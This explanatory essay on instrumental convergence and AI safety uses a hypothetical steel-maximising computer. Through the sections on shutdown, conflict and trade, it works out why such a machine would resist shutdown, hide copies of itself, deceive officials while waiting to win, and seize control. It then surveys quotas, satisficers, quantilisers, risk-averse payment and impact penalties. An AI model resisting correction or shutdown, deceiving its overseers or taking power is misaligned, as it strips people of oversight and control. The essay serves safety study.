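Premise 1 repeats the definition of a maximiser, so it is true within the story. It is much less clear whether a real machine would fit the definition. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks why an intelligent system should have desires at all, since most technology works without them. A common answer is that training will tend to eliminate agents that don't maximise expected utility (the expected score on whatever they value), because such agents can make a series of choices that leaves them worse off for certain. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes expected-utility maximisers in his own proofs but is sceptical of this answer. However, the steel argument doesn't require a perfect maximiser. A system that usually picks the plan with more expected steel, but sometimes gets it wrong, will still usually pick plans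 in which it keeps control of the mills.

Arguments of this kind need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the existing accounts don't support the frightening conclusions. That may be a gap in the arguments about goals in general, but the steel computer doesn't need such an account, because it only has to rank its options by expected tonnage and choose the highest.

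### Means to more steel

An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems with very different purposes would tend to acquire the same few instrumental goals unless their designers specifically counteracted the tendency. Bostrom developed this idea, which he called instrumental convergence, in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals because achieving them improves the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The table applies the five goals on his list to steel.

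| Instrumental goal | How it raises steel output | When it would not |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | The computer can't run the mills once it is off | A better steel computer is ready to take over |
| Keeping the same objective | A computer with another objective would make less steel | Officials would give a computer with the new objective so much more to work with that it made more steel anyway |
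| Greater intelligence | It finds better plans | The extra computing takes energy that would do more good in the furnaces |
| Better technology | Machines replace crews, and poor rock becomes usable ore | The research uses more steel than it will ever add |
| More resources | Ore, energy and transport all go into steel | Fetching them costs more than they yield |

The right-hand column shows that the computer has no attachment to itself. If engineers built a machine that was certain to make 1 per cent more steel, the computer would hand over the mills and switch itself off. It would also make copies of itself, as Omohundro expected of such systems, because losing one copy would then reduce steel production very little.

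Gallow's main objection is to premise 2. Bostrom moves from the claim that something would be useful to have to the claim that an agent will probably pursue it, and Gallow thinks this is a bad inference. He would find a billion dollars useful, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because trying would take a long time and might fail. Similarly, a machine that wants only to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather resources or improve its own mind, since both would delay the milk. Gallow is right about this, and many machines would be safer for this reason. His objection applies less to a machine that maximises steel over all time, because it has no deadline and no amount of steel is enough, so even very slow investments eventually yield more steel than they use up. If the order covers only this year's tonnage, far fewer investments would yield enough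 steel in time to be worthwhile.

Keeping the same objective is the most disputed item on the list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. An agent that drops a goal isn't neglecting the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. Suppose engineers plan to replace the steel objective with a wheat objective on Monday. If they succeed, the computer grows wheat on Monday afternoon and has made no mistake in reasoning. But on Sunday it still judges the planned change by the steel objective, and the change would mean less steel. A maximiser therefore locks the engineers out, whether or not rationality requires every agent to do the same.

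Defenders of goal preservation often compare the machine to a pacifist who refuses a pill that would make him want to kill. He may refuse because he believes that killing is wrong. In a forum discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one of its authors accepts that such a belief could be a reason not to change one's goals, but points out that the thesis of instrumental convergence doesn't assume any moral truths. The comparison therefore fits the steel computer poorly, since its only reason to refuse a new goal would be that less steel would get made.

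### The price of preventing a shutdown

Premise 3 is open to doubt because the officials gave the order themselves and are pleased with the early results. If they are very unlikely to intervene, the computer might seem to have no reason to do anything about them.

Let q be the chance that people will switch the computer off if it takes no precautions. Let H be the total steel it expects to make if it stays on, and h the total if people switch it off and run the mills themselves. A precaution that costs c tonnes of steel and rules out a shutdown is worth taking if

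H − c > (1 − q)H + qh, which simplifies to c < q(H − h).

An order to maximise steel has no upper limit, so the computer would lose an enormous amount of output if it were shut down, and even a small risk of shutdown justifies a great deal of precaution. Suppose it would make 1.4 × 10¹⁸ tonnes of steel if left running, equal to the mass of iron in the Earth's crust, but only a trillion tonnes if shut down, which is more than 500 years of present world output. If the chance of shutdown is one in a million, the computer will give up as much as 1.4 trillion tonnes to remove that risk.

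The computer could take precautions without violence, such as hiding copies of itself or persuading officials that it plans to stop at a sensible amount of steel. The easiest may be to keep the officials happy until the machines can do without crews. Humans might therefore be slow to notice the conflict. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes the general outcome as an "adversarial relationship with humans who don't want them to succeed".

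Premise 4 is the easiest to doubt, because intelligence alone does not stop a soldier from cutting a cable. If an attempt to disable the off switch works with probability p, and a failed attempt leads to certain shutdown, the attempt is worth making only if p is greater than 1 − q, where q is the probability of shutdown if the computer leaves the switch alone. A computer with a one-in-a-million risk of shutdown should leave the switch alone unless it is almost sure of success. Once the ministry has announced that it will turn the computer off tomorrow, q is close to 1, and almost any attempt is worth making. The computer is therefore more dangerous when people are openly disputing whether to shut it down than when nobody seems likely to use the switch.

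### Knowing what the ministry meant

Many people first object that a superintelligence would know the ministry didn't mean the order literally. It would see that the officials wanted prosperity and would be horrified by famine. On this view premise 5 is false, because anything intelligent enough to take over a country would understand why it shouldn't.

The usual reply is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. The computer understands the officials very well and uses this understanding to predict when they will become alarmed. Similarly, most people know that a taste for sugar helped their ancestors survive when food was scarce, but knowing this doesn't reduce the craving.

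The thesis agrees with David Hume, who held that reason alone never moves anyone to act and only shows people how to get what they already want. If he was right, learning what the ministry meant would not by itself give the computer a new aim. Other philosophers, many of them following Immanuel Kant, hold that reason can set aims too. Some also think that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without feeling at least some reluctance to do it, so a machine that understood ethics could not be wholly indifferent to it. But the computer might know what people call wrong without judging it wrong itself, as an anthropologist can describe a taboo without sharing it. Or it might feel reluctant and make steel anyway, as people do when they knowingly act badly. Even if the Kantian view is right, moral understanding would save the starving country only if an intelligent machine could not avoid acquiring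 it and it outweighed the machine's other motives.

Orthogonality is a claim about what is possible, but the practical question is what engineers are likely to build. Gallow grants the thesis for the sake of argument but suggests that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the countless other things it could want. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses Russell's example of a superintelligence that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans. It refused and gave moral reasons. He concludes that crude, hard-coded goals are a poor model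 of how a future system would receive its instructions.

This is some evidence that training can produce good interpreters of instructions. It is weaker evidence about conduct, because the model was answering a question rather than running hospitals. Experiments that give models tasks and tools are a better test of conduct. But Thorstad's point does identify the source of the disagreement. If the engineers build a computer whose objective is to do what the ministry meant, rather than to maximise steel, premise 5 is false of that computer, and it will stop when the officials ask it to. Such an objective is much easier to specify if the machine understands people, because the engineers can refer to people's wishes without listing them. Somebody still has to make those wishes the objective, and the ministry in the story didn't.

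### Other values in the objective

Thorstad also argues that usefulness is a poor guide to behaviour when an agent cares about several things. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. He separates three claims that writers on instrumental convergence tend to treat as one. The weakest is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents will pursue power. The argument for catastrophe needs the strongest claim, that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a related point about countries. A state can seek power without obliterating its competitors, since it may give at least modest weight to foreigners' welfare.

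A modest weight on human lives might not protect them from an unbounded objective. Suppose the ministry adds human lives to the computer's score and values each one at a million tonnes of steel, worth several hundred million dollars. Eight billion lives then count for 8 × 10¹⁵ tonnes. The iron in the crust would make about 175 times as much steel, so a computer that had to choose between the two would choose the steel. Thorstad calls this kind of misalignment "rapid swamping", where feasible amounts of one good outweigh the disvalue of disempowering humanity. He doubts that people would build and release a system so badly misaligned, and says that no known case of a system learning the wrong goal comes close. He may be right about systems that learn their values from large amounts of human writing, but the ministry gave its computer a swamping objective directly.

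### A theorem about shutdown

Instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals, not just making steel. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove a version of it mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use Markov decision processes with a finite number of states, where each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities. A reward function assigns each state a number, which is the reward the agent collects whenever it is in that state. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward.

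A cut-down version of their main example has one decision about shutdown and one about what to do afterwards:

```
start --- accept shutdown ---> off
      \-- stay on ---> control room ---> make steel
                                    \--> make tractors
```

The agent stays permanently in whichever of the three final states it reaches, and it cares only about the reward there. Suppose the final states have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Of the six possible orders, accepting shutdown is best in the two where "off" has the 3, and staying on is best in the other four. If an agent that stayed on could choose among 99 final states, shutdown would be best in only one of every hundred orders.

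Turner and colleagues measure an agent's power in a state s by

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s already, and E is the average over possible reward functions. If every reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, "off" has a POWER of 1/2. The control room has a POWER of 2/3, which is the average of the higher of two random draws.

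The proofs cover much larger environments. They compare choices across all the versions of a reward function made by shuffling which state gets which number. If one choice offers a copy of everything another offers, with the states relabelled, and certain other conditions hold, the first choice is optimal in at least as many of these versions as the second. A related result shows that, for most reward functions, agents that maximise their average reward over the long run avoid ending up in any single inescapable state. Designers often represent shutdown as such a state. In the video game *Pac-Man*, for example, staying alive is optimal for most ways of scoring the game, because death leads to a single final screen and survival leaves thousands of possibilities open.

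The theorems have several limits, most of which Turner and colleagues acknowledge. They apply to optimal policies in finite environments, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their surroundings. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, and they leave open when power-seeking disempowers anyone else. The theorems' claims about "most" reward functions also count every shuffle of the rewards equally, although designers usually try to choose a good reward function.

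The action that gives an agent more power is not always the one most likely to be optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal only a third of the time. It is like choosing between a road that leads to three towns and a road that reaches two of them sooner. The first road gives more choice, but it is worth taking only if the third town is the best.

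### Random goals and the steel goal

Thorstad makes three criticisms of the theorem. He first argues that it supports the wrong premise. Resistance to shutdown explains why people couldn't stop a system that was already trying to disempower them, but it doesn't show that a system would try to do so.

He also objects that engineers could make the problem disappear on paper by replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the system counts sheep and from which it can never leave. By the same counting argument, most reward functions would now favour entering Dreamland. If real systems would do that, the danger has an easy remedy. But if a sophisticated agent wouldn't, because it would treat all of Dreamland much like being off, then the number of states was never good evidence about whether a system would resist shutdown.

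Finally, Thorstad argues that shuffled rewards reveal little about a particular agent. He gives the example that he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Because there are many crimes he could commit against her, most shuffles of his values would favour a crime, but it doesn't follow that he nearly became a criminal. That depends on how an agent comes by its values. In a forum exchange, Elstner accepts that Turner's results concern selection from an ensemble of agents, but adds that later work by Victoria Krakovna applies more directly to individual trained agents.

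These criticisms are persuasive against the theorem as a forecast, but they barely affect the steel argument. A steel-maximising computer would stay out of Dreamland, however large Dreamland was, because counting sheep makes no steel. It would avoid shutdown for the same reason, regardless of how many states were open to it. Its objective is already known, so its behaviour can be predicted without counting reward functions. The theorem would matter for working out whether the lesson of the steel story extends to machines whose goals are unknown.

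Gallow examines that question by imagining a superintelligence, Sia, with randomly chosen desires. He proves that in any single decision, Sia is as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse, so it is equally likely to seize the power stations or leave them alone if those are its only options. With three or more options, the probabilities can differ, and Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In his example, the three options have probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. With n options, each has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹.

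For decisions with several stages, Gallow finds two more tendencies. Sia will often keep her present desires, and she will tend to prefer acts that could lead to more choices later. Neither tendency is a drive for survival. If Sia must choose between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette that lets her choose again if she survives, and her desires are random, she will tend to favour the roulette because it opens up more possible plans. Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth but is mostly false, and that it gives at best weak support for predicting catastrophe.

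Gallow and Turner disagree partly because Gallow's Sia may care about the acts themselves. She might leave the power stations alone because she would rather do something else. A computer that counts tonnes cannot have such a preference, because a tonne counts the same however it was made.

Tarsney was partly responding to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's critique, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He compares two positions by the sets of lotteries they offer, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. If one position offers every lottery the other does and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose it. Survival usually meets this condition, because a machine that stays on can do nothing and get roughly what shutdown would have given it. Tarsney also shows that if the larger set extends the smaller in every direction, nearly every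 agent in his model will take at least a small risk to reach the position that offers it.

But he proves that no such ranking can cover every choice. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One position lets an agent eliminate any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one to a quarter, with the rest at a twelfth each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first position, which guarantees it an outcome it likes, while the second gives it an 11 in 12 chance of one. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second position, which raises its chance of getting that outcome from a ninth to a quarter. Which position gives an agent more power therefore depends on how many of the outcomes it likes.

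If using all the iron in the crust scores 1, a hundred years of world steel output at the present rate scores about 0.0000001, so almost every ordinary future is nearly worthless to the steel computer. It would choose the position that improved its chance of the extreme outcome. Tarsney expects his results to be most useful for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because most agents will find such power tempting unless they would have to give up too much to get it or can already expect to do well without it. He thinks convergence may predict rather little in a world of many strong rivals.

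### Trade and conflict

A steel-maximising machine might have reason to trade with people rather than fight them, since conflict uses up resources and people can help make steel. The economic principle of comparative advantage offers some support for this hope. Even if the machine is better than people at every task, both sides can gain when each concentrates on what it does relatively best and they trade. But the principle only compares trade with no trade, so it doesn't rule out that a machine able to take people's land and fuel would gain more by doing so.

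In the earlier economy of 100 workplaces, a computer with enough machines could make 80 tonnes of steel a day while feeding 50 people, or 100 tonnes if it removed them. If defeat meant making no steel, it would need more than an 80 per cent chance of victory to prefer war, even if the war did no damage. If it won a war that stopped all production for a year, the extra steel would make up for the lost production in four years. If the economy grew to 100,000 workplaces and the population stayed the same, feeding people would take only 0.02 per cent of the workplaces. The computer would then need to be more than 99.98 per cent sure of winning, so it would have less reason to get rid of people as it became richer.

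People need land and a planet cool enough to live on, so they would limit the computer's expansion, which that calculation leaves out. Those limits would reduce steel production far more than feeding people would. Suppose people would permit 10 billion tonnes a year for a thousand years, a total of 10¹³ tonnes, while a successful takeover would yield all the iron in the crust. A one-in-140,000 chance of success is then enough to make conflict the better choice.

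The computer's best strategy also depends on its abilities. While it needs human crews, conflict would shut the mills, so it keeps its agreements. Later it might have a 10 per cent chance of winning a conflict, but expect a 90 per cent chance if it waits ten years. Waiting is better unless the officials are more than about 89 per cent likely to stop it in the meantime. So it goes on cooperating, and an official could not easily distinguish this from the earlier stage, when it was not waiting for a chance to win. It gains by ending the arrangement only when victory is almost certain and machines can run the mills.

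A weaker computer might instead propose a settlement in which people keep the Earth and the computer takes the iron in the rest of the solar system and beyond. Both sides could prefer this to a war, since the Earth holds a tiny fraction of the matter the computer could eventually reach. But the Earth's iron could still be made into steel, so the computer would keep to the settlement only while breaking it would lose more steel than the planet could supply.

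## Ways to limit the objective

The steel computer would break an agreement over the Earth's iron because its objective has no upper limit. The simplest fix is to give it a fixed amount of steel to produce.

### Quotas and target ranges

Suppose the ministry orders a million tonnes, and the engineers build a computer that maximises the probability that at least a million tonnes exist. The mills produce the steel by ordinary means, and the computer then calculates a 99.9 per cent probability that it has succeeded. But a weighbridge may have given a wrong reading, a manager may have lied about his stocks, or thieves may be on their way to the warehouse. Weighing the steel again, making some spare tonnes and posting guards would each raise the probability a little. Nothing else counts in the objective, so the computer does all three and looks for more precautions.

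Bostrom argues that for an AI told to make a million paperclips and then stop, recounting them has a higher expected score than halting. His reason, in a passage from his book quoted in the blog post *Superintelligence* (2020), is that a reasonable AI "never assigns exactly zero probability to it having failed to achieve its goal". *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of the same chapter, gives a version with only ten paperclips. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as a goal that also penalises plans with very wide effects.

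A quota makes violence less attractive. Once the computer has a 99.9 per cent chance of meeting its quota, it can gain at most another 0.1 percentage points, so it would lower its score by starting any conflict that carried more than a one in a thousand chance of losing the steel. A computer with no quota might fight with only one chance in 140,000 of winning. But a superintelligence that was almost certain to win would still gain slightly by taking control, and it would gain more by acting early. If there is a 10 per cent chance that officials will cancel the order before the mills finish, stopping them could add up to 10 percentage points to the probability of success.

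A deadline also helps. If the objective counts only the steel that exists at midnight on 31 December, nothing the computer does in January can affect its score. But the objective still allows any means before midnight, and the computer can never be completely sure that midnight has passed. If it thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that its clocks are wrong, and the objective doesn't penalise effort, it will keep guarding the steel.

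A penalty on effort makes tiny gains like these not worth pursuing. Suppose each round of checks cuts the chance of failure tenfold, and the computer loses a millionth of a point for each round. Starting from a 1-in-1,000 chance of failure, the first three rounds are worth doing. The fourth would gain only 0.0000009 of a point, less than the penalty, so the computer stops. If the penalty for seizing the country were a thousand times as large as for one round of checks, seizing it would never be worthwhile, because it would gain less than a thousandth of a point. But this works only if the penalty covers the harm that people care about. If the engineers penalise the computer only for its own electricity use, it can order soldiers to do the guarding, or build a second machine whose electricity doesn't count.

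The ministry could also set a range, such as 0.9 to 1.1 million tonnes, so that the computer can't guard against a short count by making far too much. Similar ranges for food and heat would keep those goods at sensible levels without anyone having to decide how much steel a loaf is worth. Suppose ordinary methods produce the midpoint of the steel range on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 50,000 tonnes. Output would land in the range about 95 per cent of the time, which leaves the computer a reason to tighten its control. With a range of 0.7 to 1.3 million tonnes, output would fall outside only about twice in a billion attempts. A wider range removes the doubt that comes from imprecise methods, but the computer would still have a reason to control people because of the doubt that comes from strikes, wars and ministers who change their minds.

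### Satisficers

If the trouble comes from trying to gain the last thousandth of probability, the engineers could build a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option scoring above a set threshold. Suppose the threshold is a 95 per cent chance of making a million tonnes of steel. Running the mills as usual gives a 97 per cent chance, so the computer has no need to weigh the steel again.

But seizing the national grid might give 99.9 per cent, which is also good enough. A satisficer has no reason to prefer the milder plan, so its behaviour depends on how it searches. If it starts from what the mills did last month and takes the first plan that passes, it will probably behave well. If it considers plans in an order that no human would choose, the first acceptable plan it finds may be to seize the grid.

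The threshold can also permit long-shot gambles if it applies to expected tonnage. A plan with a one-in-a-billion chance of yielding 10¹⁸ tonnes has an expected output of a billion tonnes, a thousand times the quota, but will almost certainly produce nothing.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) also objects that a satisficer might build a maximiser. The steel computer could meet its threshold by writing a program that maximises steel and giving it control of the mills. This would be a very effective way to make a million tonnes, and the satisficer's rule would not penalise the billions of tonnes that followed.

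### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a rule that limits how often a system takes unusual actions. Her quantiliser works as follows:

1. Take a set of possible actions, with the probability that an ordinary decision-maker, such as a human steel director, would choose each one.
2. Rank the actions by expected score.
3. Keep the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the probability.
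4. Choose one of those at random, in proportion to its original probability.

With q = 0.01, the computer picks at random from the best 1 per cent of what human directors would do. With q = 1, it imitates them, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions that a director might take.

Taylor's guarantee follows from the last two steps. Let D(a) be the probability that an ordinary director takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser does. The actions it keeps have a total probability of q, so it must divide each of their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. No action's probability can therefore rise by more than a factor of 1/q:

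Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

If h(a) is the harm an action does, and harm is never negative, multiplying by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)h(a).

The left side is the quantiliser's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the ordinary director's. If a director causes a disaster once in a million decisions, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in 10,000. It reaches this limit only if every disastrous action is in the top 1 per cent, which may well be true for steel. A maximiser would choose a disastrous action every time if that action scored best.

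The engineers don't need to know which actions are disastrous. *Embedded Agency* describes this as appealing because people can trust a class of actions without having to trust any particular one. Taylor also proved that if designers know only that an ordinary policy has limited expected harm, no other method gets a better score than this rule for the same worst-case limit on harm. A comment in the forum discussion *Explained simply quantilizers* explains this result in plain words.

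The rule is also stricter than the KL penalty that developers use to keep a language model close to its original version. In Kwa and colleagues' example, a model's chance of an extreme action could rise from one in 10¹⁸ to one in 100,000 with almost no penalty. That is a 10-trillion-fold increase, whereas a quantiliser with q = 0.01 could raise the chance at most 100-fold.

The guarantee is weak if the ordinary actions are themselves harmful. If the engineers took them from the records of Chinese officials in 1958, they would include melting down cooking pots and sending harvesters to work at the furnaces. The rule also gives little protection if every conceivable action is equally likely at the start. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the theorem about shutdown to other ways of making decisions, including quantilisers of this sort. In the earlier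 example with "off" and 99 other final states, a quantiliser that starts with equal probabilities and has a random goal will end up off one time in 100, as a maximiser would.

Safety also limits what a quantiliser can achieve. If only one director in a million would think of a brilliant new furnace, the computer needs a q of about one in a million to have a good chance of choosing it. The upper bound on the probability of disaster is then 1, which gives no protection.

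Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. A computer that decides once a day for 30 years makes about 11,000 decisions. If one in 10,000 is disastrous, it has about a two-in-three chance of causing at least one disaster, compared with 1 per cent for an ordinary director. A plan can also consist of steps that are disastrous only in combination. If the computer quantilises each of ten steps independently, a particular sequence could become up to 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as likely. The engineers can avoid this by treating the whole sequence as a single action. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version for sequences of decisions, though it still needs a description of how an ordinary director would behave.

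A quantiliser might build a maximiser too. According to MIRI, it will not do so if building one would be bizarre compared with its ordinary actions. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantiliser has no special reason to build machines that follow the same rule. Whether building a maximiser would be bizarre depends on what people ordinarily do. Steel firms already buy software that optimises their production schedules, so a computer that copied their managers would sometimes install an optimiser. Whether that was safe would depend on how capable the optimiser was.

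Experiments have given mixed results. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested quantilisers on three computer games with deliberately faulty scores. In one, a car had to reach a finishing line at the top of a hill, but its score rewarded it for being far to the right. A maximiser trained on this score stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing. In another, a one-legged robot that had to hop forwards earned points for leaning forwards, and the maximiser learned to fall over. In the third, a pinball player could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey treated as cheating. He trained the quantilisers to copy the highest-scoring games from sets of 901, 3,835 and 380 human games respectively.

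The quantilisers did better than the maximisers in all three games. Compared with plain imitation of the human players, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 did much better at hopping, but the quantilisers did slightly worse in the other two games. In theory, they should have done best at pinball, where the score could only overestimate a player's true performance. Carey proves that this is the condition under which quantilising gives a better guarantee than its rivals. If a score might also underestimate performance without limit, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

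### Diminishing returns

A curved score can discourage extreme plans while still letting the computer maximise. In the economy of a hundred workers, which could make only 100 units in all, adding the square roots of steel and food led to an even mixture. But 50 tonnes of steel and 50 units of food score 14.1, the same as 200 tonnes of steel with no food, so a computer that could make more than 200 tonnes by closing the farms would close them.

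A steeper curve only raises the price. If the score adds logarithms instead, the computer will never cut food to zero, but it will cut food to a hundredth of its old level whenever that lets it make more than 100 times as much steel. Only a ceiling removes the temptation completely. If the score is

(1 − exp(−s/50)) + (1 − exp(−f/50)),

then 50 of each scores 1.26, while any amount of steel without food scores less than 1. This protects food however much steel the computer learns to make. It doesn't protect heat, which isn't in the formula.

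Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, uses a ceiling of this kind to make cooperation worthwhile for an AI whose goal turns out to be wrong. They propose training AI systems to value wealth w by

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw),

where α sets how quickly extra wealth stops mattering. People would then pay the AI for its work and let it spend the money on its own goals, subject to some checks. An agent with this curve is risk-averse, meaning that it will accept less on average in return for more certainty.

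To apply their argument to steel, suppose the computer thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of taking over, and a 51 per cent chance that the ministry will keep a promise to give it some steel. If it values every tonne equally, the ministry would have to offer it almost as much as a takeover would yield. If its score is 1 − exp(−S/k), with k equal to a billion tonnes, an offer of about 4 billion tonnes, or roughly two years of world output, is enough. Forethought does the same calculation with money. With α at 0.01 per dollar, a payment worth 394 dollars in total, or about 10 cents a day, would be enough.

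The curve shouldn't be too steep, because a very risk-averse AI would rather have a 99 per cent chance of stealing a small sum than a 51 per cent chance of earning a larger one. With a much gentler curve, where α is one in a million, the necessary payment rises to about 3.94 million dollars, which Forethought thinks could still be good value for superintelligent labour.

But no payment will be enough if the computer thinks a takeover is more likely to succeed than the ministry is to pay. Forethought accepts this and expects the proposal to work mainly on earlier, weaker systems, which might be paid to reveal their true goals or help with safety research. The proposal doesn't cover the steel computer later in the story, which has machines in every mill and little to fear from anyone. Risk aversion could even give such a machine a small reason to take control, since a world run by people is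 less predictable. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that slightly higher payments would outweigh this reason as long as the machine still trusts people to pay.

Researchers have started to test whether training can produce this attitude. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four open language models to behave as if they had read them. They set α at 0.01, so the target agent prefers a guaranteed $39 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, but prefers the gamble to a guaranteed $37. Training made all four models more cautious. The two Gemma models came close to how they behaved when given the description, while the two Qwen models improved much less.

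The Qwen models nevertheless adapted best to new forms of the questions, such as when the choice was part of a longer task. They chose correctly 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for models trained directly on the original question format. The training also made the larger Gemma model too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of caution, and it strengthened all four models' preference for immediate rewards. Dhoot and colleagues posed hypothetical choices about money, so their results are weak evidence about what a system would do if it could seize a steel industry.

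Current commercial models are already somewhat risk-averse, but not nearly enough for this proposal. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how much expected value models would give up to avoid a gamble. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5 per cent at the lowest stakes and about 15 per cent at an expected value of 10 million dollars. Even an agent with Forethought's gentler curve would give up 93 per cent at that level, valuing a 50 per cent chance of 20 million dollars at about 0.7 million. Because the models' risk aversion rose with the stakes, a test with small sums also can't show how a model would behave with large ones.

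Thornley and MacAskill propose a risk-averse agent, which, unlike Taylor's quantiliser, still maximises its expected score. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, one of them calls training a quantiliser an open problem.

### Penalties for side effects

The engineers could also subtract points for every change the computer makes to the world beyond the steel, an idea suggested by Bostrom's exception for goals that penalise wide effects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of holding everything else constant is the strictest version, but it requires a list of everything else. Researchers have therefore looked for a way to measure impact without such a list.

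Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proposes attainable utility preservation (AUP). The engineers choose several auxiliary goals, which may be random, and penalise the computer for changing how well it could achieve them. If R is the reward for steel, its score for taking action a is

R(a) − (λ/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|,

where n is the number of auxiliary goals, Qᵢ(a) is how well it could go on to achieve goal i after taking the action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The comparison is with doing nothing at that moment.

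Suppose that turning the grain lorries into ore carriers would add 10 tonnes of steel, reduce the computer's ability to deliver grain by 30 points and increase its ability to move ore by 20. The average size of these changes is 25 points. With λ = 1, the action scores 10 − 25 = −15, so the computer leaves the lorries alone. With λ = 0.1, it scores 10 − 2.5 = 7.5, so the computer converts them. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, so the computer would lose points for seizing the power stations even if nobody's supply was cut off.

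Agents with this penalty avoided irreversible side effects in small grid worlds. Turner then tested the penalty in larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules produce complicated patterns that are easy to disrupt. The agent finished its task and avoided many side effects even when the penalty protected its ability to achieve just one randomly generated goal.

These worlds were far simpler than an economy, and a planning computer would expose several weaknesses in the formula. It measures what the computer could do rather than what people have. A computer that stopped heating the flats but could start again at any moment would lose little of its ability to heat them, even while people were freezing. It could also build a second machine to take the coal, then restrict itself so that its own abilities stayed the same. Doing nothing is also a poor baseline.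 If the computer already runs the power stations, doing nothing may put out the lights, and the penalty would count against keeping them on.

Choosing λ is difficult because the ministry wants some large effects, such as new railways and a richer population, and the penalty discourages large effects whether or not they are good. The engineers can start with a λ so high that the computer does nothing useful, then lower it slowly and stop as soon as the computer does something useful, but they have no guarantee that its first useful plan will be safe.

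### Uncertainty about the objective

All of these repairs leave the computer sure of its objective. Stuart Russell and his colleagues have instead studied machines that don't know what they should maximise. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share one payoff, but only the person knows what it is at the start, so the machine has to learn it from what the person says and does.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to show when a machine would let people switch it off. The machine is considering an action that is worth U to a person, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of zero, or tell the person its plan and wait. If it waits, the person can let it act or switch it off.

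Suppose the steel computer is deciding whether to send the coal for the flats to the mills. It thinks this would be worth either 10 or −20 to the ministry. If officials never make mistakes, they will allow the plan only if it is worth 10, so waiting for their decision replaces the possible −20 with 0. The table shows the computer's expected payoffs.

| Computer's confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait for officials who never err | Wait for officials who err 5% of the time |
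|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with perfect officials, waiting is best whenever the machine gives some chance to the plan being good and some to its being bad. The machine treats a shutdown as evidence that the plan was bad, whereas a maximiser of tonnage would treat it only as lost steel.

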